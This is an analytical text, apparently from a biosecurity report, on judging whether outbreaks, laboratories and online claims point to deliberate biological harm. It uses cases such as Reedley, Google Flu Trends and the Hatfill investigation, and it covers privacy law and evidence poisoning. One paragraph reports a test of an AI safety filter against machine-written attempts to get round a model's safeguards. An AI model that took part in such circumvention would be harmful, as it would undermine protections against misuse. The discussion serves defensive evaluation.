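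### Why an outbreak is not evidence of an attack

Outbreaks with no known cause are common. Honeyman and colleagues followed 310 of them, and only 14% had a reported cause within three months. The share was 40% in high-income countries and 11% in poorer ones. The reported causes included norovirus, malaria and carbon monoxide poisoning. Outbreaks usually stay unexplained because nobody ran the right test or published the result, especially where laboratories are scarce.

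Health officials can also mistake a deliberate attack for an ordinary outbreak. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with *Salmonella*, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials detected the outbreak quickly and traced it to the salad bars, but at first they blamed poor hygiene among food handlers. A criminal investigation revealed the attack a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused some of his followers.

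Identifying the microbe may not show whether an outbreak was deliberate, because an attacker can use a natural strain and a laboratory strain can escape by accident. Investigators look for a disease far outside its normal range, cases that all begin at about the same time, an unusual route of infection, or a strain that matches a laboratory's stock. Each of these can have an innocent cause. For example, a traveller can carry a disease to a new continent, and a single contaminated meal can make hundreds of people ill at once.

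### Scoring natural and unnatural outbreaks

The best-known method for weighing such clues is the Grunow-Finke tool, which two German researchers published in 2002. It has 11 main criteria, including the political setting, the strain, the route of transmission and the speed of spread. An assessor scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 3. The total indicates how likely a deliberate release is. *Mathematical models and analysis tools for risk assessment of unnatural epidemics* lists it among several questionnaire-style tools.

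Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre later tested the tool on 11 historical outbreaks, eight unnatural and three natural. It correctly classified all three natural outbreaks but only three of the eight unnatural ones, a sensitivity of 38%. They then removed some criteria, changed the weights and threshold, and added a criterion for suspicious circumstances. The recalibrated tool correctly classified all 11 outbreaks and two more that they had held back, one unnatural and one natural.

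This is weak evidence that the new version would work on the next outbreak. The researchers tried 238 versions on 11 cases, so one of them could fit the cases partly by luck. Even without that problem, correctly classifying all three natural outbreaks is statistically compatible with a true specificity as low as 29%. Someone assessing a historical case may also already know about a confession or a secret laboratory, information that would not be available in the first weeks of a new outbreak.

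Because attacks are rare, most alarms would be false. If one in 1,000 unexplained outbreaks is unnatural, a tool with 95% specificity would wrongly flag about 50 natural outbreaks for each unnatural one.

COVID-19 shows how hard it is to interpret a score. Chen and colleagues scored it 41 out of 60 with the recalibrated tool, which favours an unnatural origin. *Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019* used another method, which gave 17 points to an accidental release and 12 to a natural outbreak of a new or re-emerging pathogen. But that method applied 33 criteria to the accident and only 27 to the natural outbreak, because the other six concern a perpetrator. As a share of the criteria applied, the scores are 52% and 44%, a small difference.

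COVID-19 cannot serve as a test of either method because its origin is still disputed. The scores depend on the assessors' own answers, which were often based on incomplete data. The tools are more useful as checklists of what to find out next, and for that purpose the individual answers matter more than the total score. A formal UN investigation, for instance, could collect samples and interview patients to supply missing answers.

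### Google Flu Trends

Some methods use traces of people's behaviour to look for disease before anybody has reported it. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated levels of influenza-like illness from internet searches. Google tested 50 million search terms against past figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and chose the 45 that fitted best. The official figures took one to two weeks to appear, so an accurate estimate from the day's searches would have been very useful.

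Google Flu Trends first failed in 2009, when it underestimated the spring wave of the H1N1 pandemic. Google revised the system, which then began to overestimate. In early 2013 *Nature* reported that its estimate of doctor visits for influenza-like illness was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Flu Trends had overestimated in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

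Lazer and colleagues identified two main problems. First, Google compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by coincidence. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, follow the flu season because both peak in winter. Google's researchers removed the obvious cases, but Lazer and colleagues still called the original system "part flu detector, part winter detector". Second, Google kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably led healthy people to search for flu terms. Google blamed heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season, which could have had the same effect.

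A much simpler method, projecting forward from two-week-old CDC figures, had an average error about a third smaller than that of Google's search-based estimates. Combining the two sources cut the error to about half of Google's, so the searches contained useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Google Flu Trends was easy to check because official flu figures came out every week. No such figures exist for secret laboratory accidents, so an analyst who built a similar detector for them might never learn that it had stopped working.

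### The Wuhan car parks

In June 2020 Nsoesie, Rader and colleagues posted *Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan China indicates early disease activity in the Fall of 2019*. They counted cars outside six Wuhan hospitals in 111 commercial satellite images taken between January 2018 and April 2020. They also examined how often people searched for "cough" and "diarrhea" on Baidu, China's main search engine.

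Researchers found that traffic at six Wuhan hospitals rose steeply from August 2019 and peaked in December. Five of the six had their highest relative car counts in September and October, when online searches for cough and diarrhoea were also high. At Tianyou Hospital, the count rose from 171 cars on a day in October 2018 to 285 a year later. The researchers argued that coughs rise every flu season but that diarrhoea was more specific to COVID-19. They inferred that the disease might have been spreading well before December, but acknowledged that they could not confirm that the virus had caused the extra traffic.

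BBC reporters found problems with both kinds of data. Tall buildings hid parts of the car parks in the published images, so the number of visible cars depended on the satellite's angle. Tianyou Hospital also had an underground car park, which satellite images could not show. The search data were for a Chinese phrase meaning "symptoms of diarrhoea", but searches for the more common word "diarrhoea" had fallen from August.

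Paul Digard, a virologist at the University of Edinburgh, thought the idea had some merit but objected that the study had looked only at Wuhan. If car parks in other Chinese cities had also filled up that autumn, a local outbreak would be a poor explanation. New clinics, rising car ownership, roadworks or an ordinary stomach bug could all have increased traffic or searches. The images also gave only 140 usable counts, fewer than one per hospital per month, so a few busy days could create an apparent trend.

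Genetic evidence also points to a later start. In 2021, Pekar and colleagues used differences between early virus genomes to estimate that the first human case in Hubei occurred between mid-October and mid-November 2019. An earlier infection could have occurred and died out, but it is very unlikely to have caused enough illness to fill hospital car parks in August.

Nsoesie and colleagues would have had a stronger case if they had chosen their search terms and comparison cities before looking at the data. An analyst could also have checked for other signs of a real outbreak, such as absent workers, unusual drug purchases or stored patient samples that later tested positive.

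### What public sequence archives contain

Biologists who publish genetic research often deposit the raw data in a public archive such as the US government's Sequence Read Archive. The raw data consist of millions of short pieces of sequence, called reads, which come from everything in the sample, including microbes the researchers weren't studying. Some reads come from other people's samples, because sequencing centres run many samples on the same machines, and a little material or data can end up under the wrong label.

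Unexpected viruses are common in public genetic data. In 2022, Edgar and colleagues searched 5.7 million archived samples and found more than 100,000 previously unknown RNA viruses, most of them presumably natural. Csabai and Solymosi found fragments of SARS-CoV-2 in data from Antarctic soil samples that a company in Shanghai had sequenced. The fragments most likely came from contamination at the company.

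Contamination in public genetic data can still reveal unpublished work. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined rice data that Huazhong Agricultural University in Wuhan generated in early 2020. They found the genome of a bat coronavirus related to the one that causes MERS, a severe respiratory disease. The genome was attached to DNA that laboratories use to copy and alter genomes, so it could not have come from a natural infection of the rice plants or of a bat in the field. They also found most of a gene from the MERS virus itself. They inferred that somebody had built an unpublished system for altering this group of viruses, had probably combined parts of two of them, and was apparently doing gain-of-function research.

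The evidence for a laboratory-made clone is strong, but each further inference is weaker. An analyst cannot tell from the reads who made the clone, because the contamination could have come from another customer of the same sequencing centre. Two separate samples could also leave a mixture of viral genes in the data, so an analyst would want single reads that span the join between the genes. Researchers make such clones for lawful reasons, including vaccine development and studies of how bat viruses might infect people. Work done in 2020 may have gone unpublished only because it was unfinished. DNA in a sequencing machine is not evidence that live virus escaped, and this virus is too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have been its source.

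The next step would be to ask the university where it had the rice sequenced and whether that sequencing centre was handling coronavirus samples at the time. Analysts could also look for the same clone in other data from the same machine, and for later papers or grants that describe it.

### Sequences removed from an archive

In 2021 Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, noticed that a published table listed a set of early SARS-CoV-2 sequences from Wuhan that was no longer in the Sequence Read Archive. Bloom recovered copies from Google's cloud storage and used them to reconstruct partial sequences of 13 viruses from early in the epidemic.

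The sequences Bloom recovered lacked some mutations common in viruses from the Huanan seafood market, and in this respect they were closer to related bat viruses. Bloom inferred that the market samples did not fully represent the viruses in Wuhan at the start of the outbreak. Bloom also wrote in the first version of the paper that there was no plausible scientific reason for the deletion, and that somebody had probably wanted to obscure the data's existence.

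The US National Institutes of Health, which runs the archive, said that the Chinese researchers had asked it in June 2020 to withdraw the data, explaining that they were updating it and submitting it to another database. Chinese officials later said that the journal had cut the statement telling readers where to find the data, so the researchers thought they no longer needed to keep it in the archive. The researchers put the data in a Chinese archive after Bloom's paper appeared.

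Other virologists pointed out that the Chinese team's own article, published in June 2020, had listed the important mutations. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, though few people had noticed the list, and the raw data were much easier to reuse. The motive for the deletion is uncertain, but Bloom's argument about early viruses doesn't depend on it, and other researchers could check the argument by repeating the analysis.

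An analyst can save a dated copy of an archive's index at regular intervals and compare the copies to see which records have disappeared. Most removals will have ordinary causes, such as duplicates, errors or privacy, so a missing record is a reason to ask the depositor what happened.

### Recognising engineered DNA

Machine learning can help determine whether someone engineered a suspicious sequence and, if so, who did. Software can do well at detecting engineering that resembles examples in its training data. Tay and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Synsor to distinguish natural from engineered plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and that laboratories often use to move genes. Synsor was more than 99% accurate.

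Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms in a sample with millions of natural fragments. Correctly flagged DNA may also be harmless, because sewage and soil can contain engineered DNA from lawful research, medicine and crops.

Research on the second question has mostly used plasmids from Addgene, a non-profit that stores and sends them to laboratories. Genetic engineers have habits, such as reusing favourite parts, that a model can learn to associate with a laboratory. Nielsen and Voigt (2018) trained a model that ranked the right laboratory first 48% of the time and in its top ten 70% of the time. Alley and colleagues (2020) raised these figures to about 70% and 85%. In a public competition that Crook and colleagues described in 2022, the best entries reached about 82% and 95%.

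These results are impressive, since ten random guesses would include the right laboratory less than 1% of the time. However, the competition had only 1,314 possible answers, one of which was a single category for all the laboratories with too few plasmids to learn from. A model can't identify a laboratory that is missing from its training data, and a secret programme is unlikely to have sent its plasmids to Addgene. Unless the software has a "none of these" option, it will attribute the plasmid to the known laboratory with the most similar design habits.

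Accuracy also depends on how similar the test sequences are to the training data. Laboratories often make a new plasmid by changing an old one slightly. If one version is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model can score well just by recognising the plasmid family. Alley and colleagues therefore kept related plasmids together when they divided their data. When the competition's organisers later tried the winning models on newly deposited plasmids, accuracy fell but remained far above chance. Whole viruses and AI-generated designs differ even more from ordinary plasmids, so a model's accuracy on plasmids is a poor guide to how well it would identify the source of either.

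Even a correct match identifies a style or a source of parts, but not necessarily the person responsible, because laboratories share plasmids through Addgene and students take their methods with them when they move. Investigators could use a list of ten likely laboratories to decide whom to ask for records and samples, but they would need those records before accusing any of them.

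## Looking for illegal laboratories and people planning harm

A private laboratory that publishes nothing and receives no grants will not appear in scientific databases or treaty reports. But it has a landlord, suppliers and neighbours, and its owner may have registered companies or been sued. Two linked sites in the western United States left many such records, but officials found one because of a garden hose and the other because of a tip.

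### The Reedley warehouse

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Inside she found freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 laboratory mice. The man in charge, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada who called himself David He. The FBI closed its first inquiry after about two months because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a congressional report on the case. (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party.)

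When CDC staff visited in May 2023, they listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents from labels, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. They tested nothing, though news stories often treat the list as a record of what the laboratory contained. Many other vials had no label, or had a code that officials never fully deciphered. Local officials destroyed the samples that July under a court order, so nobody can test them now.

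The best-known detail in the Reedley case is a freezer labelled "Ebola". KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) attributes the discovery to the CDC, but the CDC's report did not mention it. Local officials and contractors reported the label while clearing the building. They had no photograph, the containers inside were not labelled "Ebola", and they had destroyed the contents by the time the CDC answered their email. Written statements support the claim that the label existed, but there is no direct evidence that the freezer held the virus.

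In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts of fraud, selling misbranded medical devices and lying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). His company had sold more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million. Colón (2026) reports in *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* that none of the convictions concerned the biological material, which surprised Reedley's city manager. As of late October, the court was due to hear Zhu's motion for a new trial on 16 November and sentence him on 14 December.

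According to the Department of Justice's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, the FDA, CDC and FBI determined that the mice and pathogens were part of a failed effort to make COVID tests at the company's earlier site in Fresno, and that they posed no risk to humans. In 2023 the congressional committee had seen no clear purpose for them in Zhu's fraud, because COVID was the only infection the company was then selling tests for.

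A failed effort could explain why the committee found pathogens but no working production line. The claim that there was no risk is harder to accept, because nobody tested the vials. The committee also found more than $1.3 million in unexplained payments from Chinese banks, which it thought might indicate money laundering. Apart from the disputed Ebola label, the committee considered the labelled pathogens inconsistent with a bioweapons programme.

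### The Las Vegas house

In April 2025 a cleaner entered the locked garage of a Las Vegas rental house and saw freezers and laboratory equipment. The cleaner later reported it, and police and the FBI searched the house on 31 January 2026. Early coverage focused on the 1,000 or more samples they removed and on a person who said they fell "deathly ill" after entering the garage.

Test results published in March were much less alarming. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that the FBI found most of the items consistent with parts for medical test kits. The FBI also found ingredients of influenza vaccines and some old influenza samples, which genetic sequencing showed were not engineered. Other samples carried personal information about patients at local medical facilities, and it is unclear how they got to the garage. Investigators speculated that the material was left over from Reedley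 or from Zhu's abandoned plan to open a medical laboratory in Las Vegas.

The testing was also limited. SNCTC's *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a set of slides from southern Nevada's counter-terrorism centre, lists 1,266 samples, of which the laboratory had tested 15. If those 15 were chosen at random and none was more dangerous than old influenza, up to 18% of all samples could still have been more dangerous (at 95% confidence). The result is more reassuring if scientists picked the samples that looked most worrying, and less so if they picked the best preserved. Some samples were too old to test, according to RedState's *Test Results Are In for Las Vegas 'Bio-Lab' Investigation* (2026). More testing was due to begin soon, according to the slides.

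The cause of the reported illnesses is unknown. In a 2026 editorial in *Global Biosecurity*, Honeyman and colleagues suggest an infection, because the cleaner fell ill five days after entering the garage and a chemical would probably have acted faster. But respiratory infections are common, and influenza usually takes one to four days to cause symptoms. Without a diagnosis, the timing is weak evidence that anything in the garage was responsible.

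The criminal charges could also mislead someone who read only the headlines. Police arrested the property manager. Spears, a reporter at KTNV, found that one charge came under a Nevada law on "weapons of mass destruction, lethal agents, toxins and delivery systems". The charge was for improperly disposing of hydrochloric acid, a common industrial chemical. Federal prosecutors separately charged the manager with illegally possessing guns, but dropped the case in June 2026. The acid charge was still pending when KTNV reported the dismissal.

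### The records that linked the two sites

Public records connected Zhu's businesses well before the Las Vegas search. A 2016 Canadian judgment described how Zhu hid behind companies he treated as interchangeable. FDA records listed one of his Chinese companies at a former Fresno address of Universal Meditech, the company that moved to Reedley. A customer had also sued Universal Meditech, and in mid-2022, months before Harper saw the hose, a court-ordered inspection of its Fresno site found animal housing that was not sealed off and pathogens stored in juice and soda containers.

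In late 2023 the House Select Committee on the CCP published a receipt for $625 that Universal Meditech had paid an accountant to set up a "Nevada holding company". According to WRTV's *Over 1,000 materials seized in illegal Las Vegas bio lab*, county records show that the Las Vegas house belonged to David Destiny Discovery LLC, which was registered to Zhu. The receipt may have been for a different company. But at about the time the committee published the receipt, somebody moved the material into the house, where it stayed for two years.

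None of these records would have revealed what was in the garage, but an analyst could have searched Nevada's company and property registers for Zhu's names and businesses in perhaps a day. Zhu had already run unlicensed laboratories in Fresno and Reedley, so the few properties tied to him were much more likely to contain another than properties chosen at random. Finding the first site this way would have been far harder, because thousands of harmless companies also get sued, change their names or share an address.

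Private records can have the same problem. The Las Vegas house used an unusual amount of electricity, but investigators associated this with drug production.

### Illness in Nevada and the 500-laboratory claim

After the Las Vegas search, Honeyman and colleagues used EPIWATCH, which collects news of outbreaks, to look for unusual illness in Nevada over the previous six months. They found:

- a reported 33% rise in 2025 in Las Vegas infections with *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus
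- hantavirus in the north of the state
- *Legionella* cases linked to a hotel in the south

The search did not establish a causal link between the laboratory and any of these outbreaks. All three pathogens have familiar sources, since *Candida auris* spreads mainly in hospitals, hantavirus usually comes from wild rodents and *Legionella* from water systems. None of them matches the influenza found in the garage. Almost any state would have a few outbreaks in six months, so comparing Nevada with earlier years and with similar states would have made the search more informative.

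The same editorial states that shipping manifests suggest "there could be over 500 labs of a similar nature" in the United States. Its only reference for this claim is a 2026 post on X by the account @TonySeruga.

Shipping manifests can't support that number by themselves. They might show that 500 American businesses received products like the ones Zhu imported, but many lawful distributors imported COVID tests during the pandemic. The manifests would not show which businesses had a laboratory, whether it held pathogens or whether it had the required permits. An illegal laboratory can also be hard to define, because Honeyman and colleagues say that no US law requires approval to open a laboratory.

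To justify the estimate, somebody would have to publish the matching rule, remove duplicate names and licensed businesses, and visit a random sample of the rest. If inspectors visited 50 of 500 addresses and found one illegal laboratory, the best estimate for the whole list would be ten. An article in Lawfare argues that American policymakers have little idea how many unauthorised laboratories exist, and the congressional committee reached a similar conclusion. Their uncertainty is a reason to count the laboratories properly, but it isn't evidence that there are 500.

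### The Cologne ricin plot

Purchases did help to expose a plot in Germany. In June 2018 police in Cologne arrested a Tunisian man who had produced ricin, a poison from castor beans. He had bought large numbers of the beans online, and German media reported that a foreign intelligence service noticed the purchases and alerted the authorities. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison, and later gave his wife eight years for her part in the plot.

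Castor beans are legal, and gardeners and jewellery makers buy them. The man had bought an unusual quantity, and his attempt to travel to Syria to join Islamic State made an innocent explanation much less likely.

An analyst using open sources could not have found these orders, because shops do not publish what their customers buy. Sellers and banks can see some of those transactions and may report a suspicious one to the police. Intelligence services can compare such reports with secret material. The Cologne case is therefore good evidence that people with access to purchase records can sometimes stop a plot, but it provides very little evidence about what public monitoring can achieve.

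Undercover work is another kind of secret collection. A Liverpool man tried to buy ricin on a hidden online market from an undercover FBI agent, who sent him a harmless powder. The buyer said he had been curious. His reasons were disputed, and prosecutors did not allege a terrorist plot, but the attempted purchase was enough to break the law. In 2015 a jury convicted him of attempting to possess a chemical weapon, and he was sentenced to eight years in prison.

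### What people write on forums

Public forums and marketplaces can show what people ask about, what they offer for sale and whether a user's interests are changing. Occasionally they contain a direct threat. An advertisement shows that somebody claims to have a product, but the seller may be a fraudster or a police officer. A username may belong to several people, or to someone in another country.

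People planning violence often tell somebody. A 2002 study by the US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 school attacks and found that in 81% of them, at least one other person had known about the attacker's idea or plan. This makes reports from friends and family valuable. But the study covered only attacks that happened, so it can't show how many people say similar things and never hurt anyone.

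Intent is particularly hard to judge in biology because many people discuss dangerous organisms without planning harm, and their posts can contain the same words as a real plotter's. A novelist may ask how a character could poison a city. A student may want to understand a news story, and a biosecurity researcher may spend years writing about attacks. Others boast or joke to shock strangers.

A post is stronger evidence that someone is planning harm if it names a specific target or date, or if it matches something the person has done offline. An interest in pathogens, an extreme opinion or a strange sense of humour is much weaker evidence. Even a specific threat may be a hoax, though police would usually need to check it.

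Schools provide some real data on false alarms. The Associated Press reported in 2025 on software that searched students' school accounts in Lawrence, Kansas, for signs of violence or self-harm. Officials judged almost two-thirds of about 1,200 flagged incidents to be non-issues, implying a precision of a little over a third. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. A search for biological attackers would probably have much lower precision, because people planning such attacks are far rarer than students in distress. The Kansas figures also don't measure how many real cases the software missed.

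Filters for AI systems have more complete error rates. In 2025 Anthropic tested a filter against 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round a Claude model's safeguards, and it stopped more than 95% of them. The model also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. If that figure is accurate, a million harmless conversations would produce 3,800 extra refusals. However, these filters look for dangerous content rather than intent, so even when they correctly recognise a dangerous question, they can't determine whether a novelist or an attacker asked it.

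### What AI companies disclose about misuse

AI companies can see questions that people ask in private, sometimes before those people have bought or posted anything. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports about accounts they have banned. Their 2025 reports mostly described hacking, fraud and covert influence campaigns, and none of the case studies described a biological weapons plot. In June 2025 OpenAI separately said that it blocked harmful biological requests, could suspend accounts that kept making them, and might notify the police in egregious cases.

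The lack of biological cases is hard to interpret. The companies may have found none, or they may have reported some to the police and kept quiet to protect an investigation. They also have good reasons to withhold users' names, their exact questions and the model's answers, which could identify an innocent person or help someone cause harm. A company could more safely publish totals, such as how many accounts its filters flagged for biological misuse, how many of those its staff reviewed, and how many it reported to the police.

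Even with those totals, outsiders could not work out how many users are planning biological harm. Suppose a company bans 30 accounts for biological misuse in one year and 60 in the next. The number of dangerous users might have doubled, but the company might also have gained users, improved its filter or adopted a stricter rule. The 60 accounts could belong to 20 people, most of them researchers testing the safeguards. To estimate a rate, analysts would need to know how many people used the service, how many of those banned intended harm, and how many people who intended harm the filter missed. Anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer would not appear in the company's figures.

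These reports are more useful as case histories. A ban is only a lead if the outcome isn't reported, but if a company explains what made an account suspicious and what an investigation later established, analysts can learn which signals correctly indicated a threat.

### Steven Hatfill and Steve Kurtz

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Steven Hatfill, a doctor who had worked at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, seemed a plausible suspect. He had helped to commission a study of anthrax sent by post and had written an unpublished novel about a biological attack on Washington.

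People outside the government added to the suspicion. A *New York Times* columnist referred to Hatfill as "Mr. Z" and urged the FBI to investigate more aggressively. In 2003 *Vanity Fair* published an article by an English professor who compared Hatfill's writings and travels with the letters and with earlier hoaxes. By then Attorney General John Ashcroft had publicly called Hatfill a "person of interest", FBI agents were following him, and he had lost a university job.

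Hatfill was innocent. In 2008 the US government agreed to pay him a settlement worth about $5.8 million and formally cleared him. The professor and the magazine's publisher had settled his separate lawsuit against them the year before. The FBI eventually concluded that another Army scientist, Bruce Ivins, had sent the letters, but Ivins died by suicide before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested that conclusion.

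Much of the public case against Hatfill was factually accurate, but a biodefence specialist is likely to know about anthrax, study possible attacks and perhaps write fiction about them. The people who compared Hatfill with an imagined attacker should also have compared him with innocent biodefence specialists.

Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. In May 2004 he called the emergency services because his wife had died in her sleep. Police who came to the house noticed laboratory equipment and called the FBI, which detained him and searched his home. His wife had died of heart failure. Within about a week, health officials declared the house safe.

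Prosecutors nevertheless looked into bioterrorism charges. They charged Kurtz and Robert Ferrell, a geneticist, with mail and wire fraud over how Ferrell obtained about $250 worth of bacteria for Kurtz. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a minor offence and received a $500 fine. A judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz in April 2008, almost four years after his wife's death. The equipment justified a quick safety check, but investigators kept going long after the original question was settled.

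### Privacy and legal limits

Public information still has some legal protection. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2000 that public information can fall within a person's private life when authorities systematically collect and store it. Under official guidance in Britain, police may need surveillance authorisation to repeatedly view a particular person's social media, even if anybody can read the posts.

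The European Union's data protection law also covers public posts about identifiable people. A research institute that builds a file on somebody needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, and should collect no more than that purpose requires. It must usually tell the person about the file. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion and political opinions. Police work falls under a separate EU law.

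In the United States, the First Amendment protects most discussion of dangerous subjects, though not genuine threats. The Privacy Act generally stops federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech, except for authorised law enforcement. Hatfill sued under this Act over officials' leaks to the press. Private researchers face fewer federal restrictions, but a false accusation can still lead to a defamation claim. They have no right to break into an account, even for research or in response to a serious threat.

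AI makes it cheap to watch thousands of named people, and the law only partly restricts this. Ghioni and colleagues warn that some advanced tools for analysing open sources need little or no human supervision. Only 69 of the 571 publications in their review dealt with governance, ethics, law or social effects. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It still allows AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

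An analyst can apply a similar rule by starting with an event, such as a specific threat or an unlicensed laboratory, and collecting names only when a check requires them. In Reedley, this rule would have justified searching for Zhu's other properties, but not monitoring his employees' social media or watching other Chinese scientists in California. The analyst should also set a date for deleting the names of people the check rules out, because an old file can make an innocent person look suspicious the next time somebody searches it.

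## Checking whether sources and AI summaries can be trusted

The estimate of 500 illegal American laboratories came from a post on X and was repeated in a journal editorial. An analyst who first saw it in the editorial might take it seriously, and one who read an AI summary of the editorial might never learn where the number came from. To check a claim, an analyst has to trace it to whoever first made it and ask how that person could have known.

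### Tracing a claim

To trace a claim or image, analysts first look for its earliest version. Searches for exact phrases, archived pages and matching images can turn up copies older than the one that spread. Nico Dekens points out in *Evidence Poisoning* (2026), a guide for open-source analysts, that the earliest surviving version is the best place to begin, though it is not always the true origin.

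The analyst then tries to identify the author. A polished website is poor evidence that its owner is reliable, because the owner controls everything on it. Serwis Naukowy UW, the University of Warsaw's science news service, describes historians and students who relied on a website's own features and so could be misled by sites that looked credible. Records that the author doesn't control, such as a university's staff list or papers with known co-authors, are more useful.

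Matching an image to a real place doesn't show when it was taken or whether it was altered, so these need separate checks. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on a street in Iran. Some investigators matched the buildings to a real location and declared the video genuine, while specialists in AI detection found blurring and odd movement that suggested someone had altered it. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS, uses the case to argue that matching a location makes an event more plausible but doesn't authenticate the footage. Likewise, a photograph of a real institute may be ten years old or have had equipment added to it.

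Mapping who copied whom matters most when a claim seems to have wide support. Three reports from late 2026 describe American limits on satellite images of the Middle East: one Egyptian (Abdel-Ghani, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, 2026), one Ukrainian (Militarnyi, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery*, 2026) and one Israeli (NEWSru.co.il, *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока*, 2026). All three summarise the same New York Times opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, so together they count as one source.

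Retellings also dropped caveats. Militarnyi identifies the article as an opinion piece and Kevin O'Connell as a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce. The Russian-language story on NEWSru.co.il attributes the news only to the newspaper and calls O'Connell the office's head. Abdel-Ghani's headline presents concealment as the reason for the limits, though the story also mentions officials' concern that Iran could use the images to find targets. Small errors like O'Connell's title help analysts trace copying, because two outlets that make the same unusual mistake probably share a source.

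Once the analyst knows how many origins a claim has, the next step is to look for a different kind of evidence. In May 2026 The Washington Post assessed damage to US military sites in the Gulf using 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media. Iran had an obvious interest in exaggerating the damage, so the newspaper compared 109 of the images with pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, as Kelevitch (2026) explains in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. The European pictures could have contradicted the Iranian images, which made them a more useful check than additional Iranian news stories.

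Analysts also need to preserve what they find, since pages change and posts disappear. Dekens recommends keeping the original address, the time of capture, the account's identity and the surrounding discussion. A screenshot without these details may be impossible to check later. An archived copy can show what a page contained on a certain day, but it doesn't make the page's claims more likely to be true.

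### Five layers of evidence poisoning

Dekens calls it "evidence poisoning" when false or misleading material contaminates public information and investigators later mistake it for evidence. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a prankster, a careless translator or a website seeking advertising revenue can contaminate the record as thoroughly as a government.

Biology is a tempting subject for disinformation because few readers can judge technical claims about it. In an essay for Centrum Balticum, Filippa Lentzos and Gemma Bowsher describe campaigns that mix scientific terms with misleading pictures and spread them through state media, messaging channels and sympathetic commentators. They cite false claims about military laboratories in Ukraine as an example.

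Dekens divides the problem into five layers. The biological examples below are illustrative, and several follow tactics that Lentzos and Bowsher describe.

| Layer | What misleads the analyst | Biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Invented or altered text, images, audio or documents | A realistic picture of a high-containment laboratory that doesn't exist |
| Identity | An invented person or organisation | A "virologist" with years of posts but no employer, papers or colleagues |
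| Consensus | Repetition that looks like agreement | Many linked accounts blame an outbreak on the same research institute |
| Context | Genuine material with a false explanation | A real photograph of vaccine production with a caption about weapons |
| Discovery | Search engines and AI tools that give misleading material prominence | An AI answer cites "several reports" of a secret laboratory that all repeat one claim |

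False context may be the hardest layer to notice, because the material passes most tests for fakery. The photograph of the vaccine plant is genuine and unaltered, and its location is correct. Lentzos and Bowsher also warn that people can reframe a genuine laboratory accident as proof of an older accusation, even though confirming the accident does not show that the accusation is true.

The layers can also reinforce one another. An invented expert comments on an invented document, linked accounts repeat the comment, a website writes it up as news, and an AI tool summarises the website. By the time an analyst sees the claim, it appears to have a document, an expert and press coverage behind it.

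### Ten reports and one document

Suppose analysts find ten reports that Arvenia, the imaginary country from earlier, runs a secret biological laboratory in a former dairy near the town of Sellin. Six are news stories, two are blog posts, one is a think-tank briefing and one is an AI search summary. The analysts' first draft reads:

> Ten sources confirm that Arvenia operates a secret biological laboratory near Sellin. Confidence: high.

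They then trace each report. The AI summary cites three of the news stories. Two of the six stories have identical text, and the other four cite one of those two. Both blogs link to a scanned document. The think-tank briefing mentions "a local source", but its author tells the analysts that this person read the document on a messaging channel. All ten reports misspell the dairy's name in the same way.

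The document is three pages long and unsigned. An anonymous account posted it on 4 March, and the analysts can find no earlier copy. It is dated 2025 but has a letterhead that the ministry replaced in 2021. The mismatch could be a forger's mistake, or an official may have used old stationery.

Analysts can become far too confident if they treat ten reports based on one document as independent. Suppose they initially put the chance of a secret laboratory at a site at 1 in 1,000, and each independent report is three times as likely to appear if the laboratory exists. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 59,049 (3¹⁰) and raise the probability to about 98%. Ten reports that all repeat one document would multiply the odds by only 3, raising the probability to about 0.3%.

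The revised statement reads:

> Ten published reports repeat a claim that Arvenia operates a secret biological laboratory near Sellin. All ten trace back to one anonymous document. The analysts found no independent evidence for the laboratory and cannot tell whether the document is genuine. They have high confidence that the reports share one origin and low confidence that the laboratory exists.

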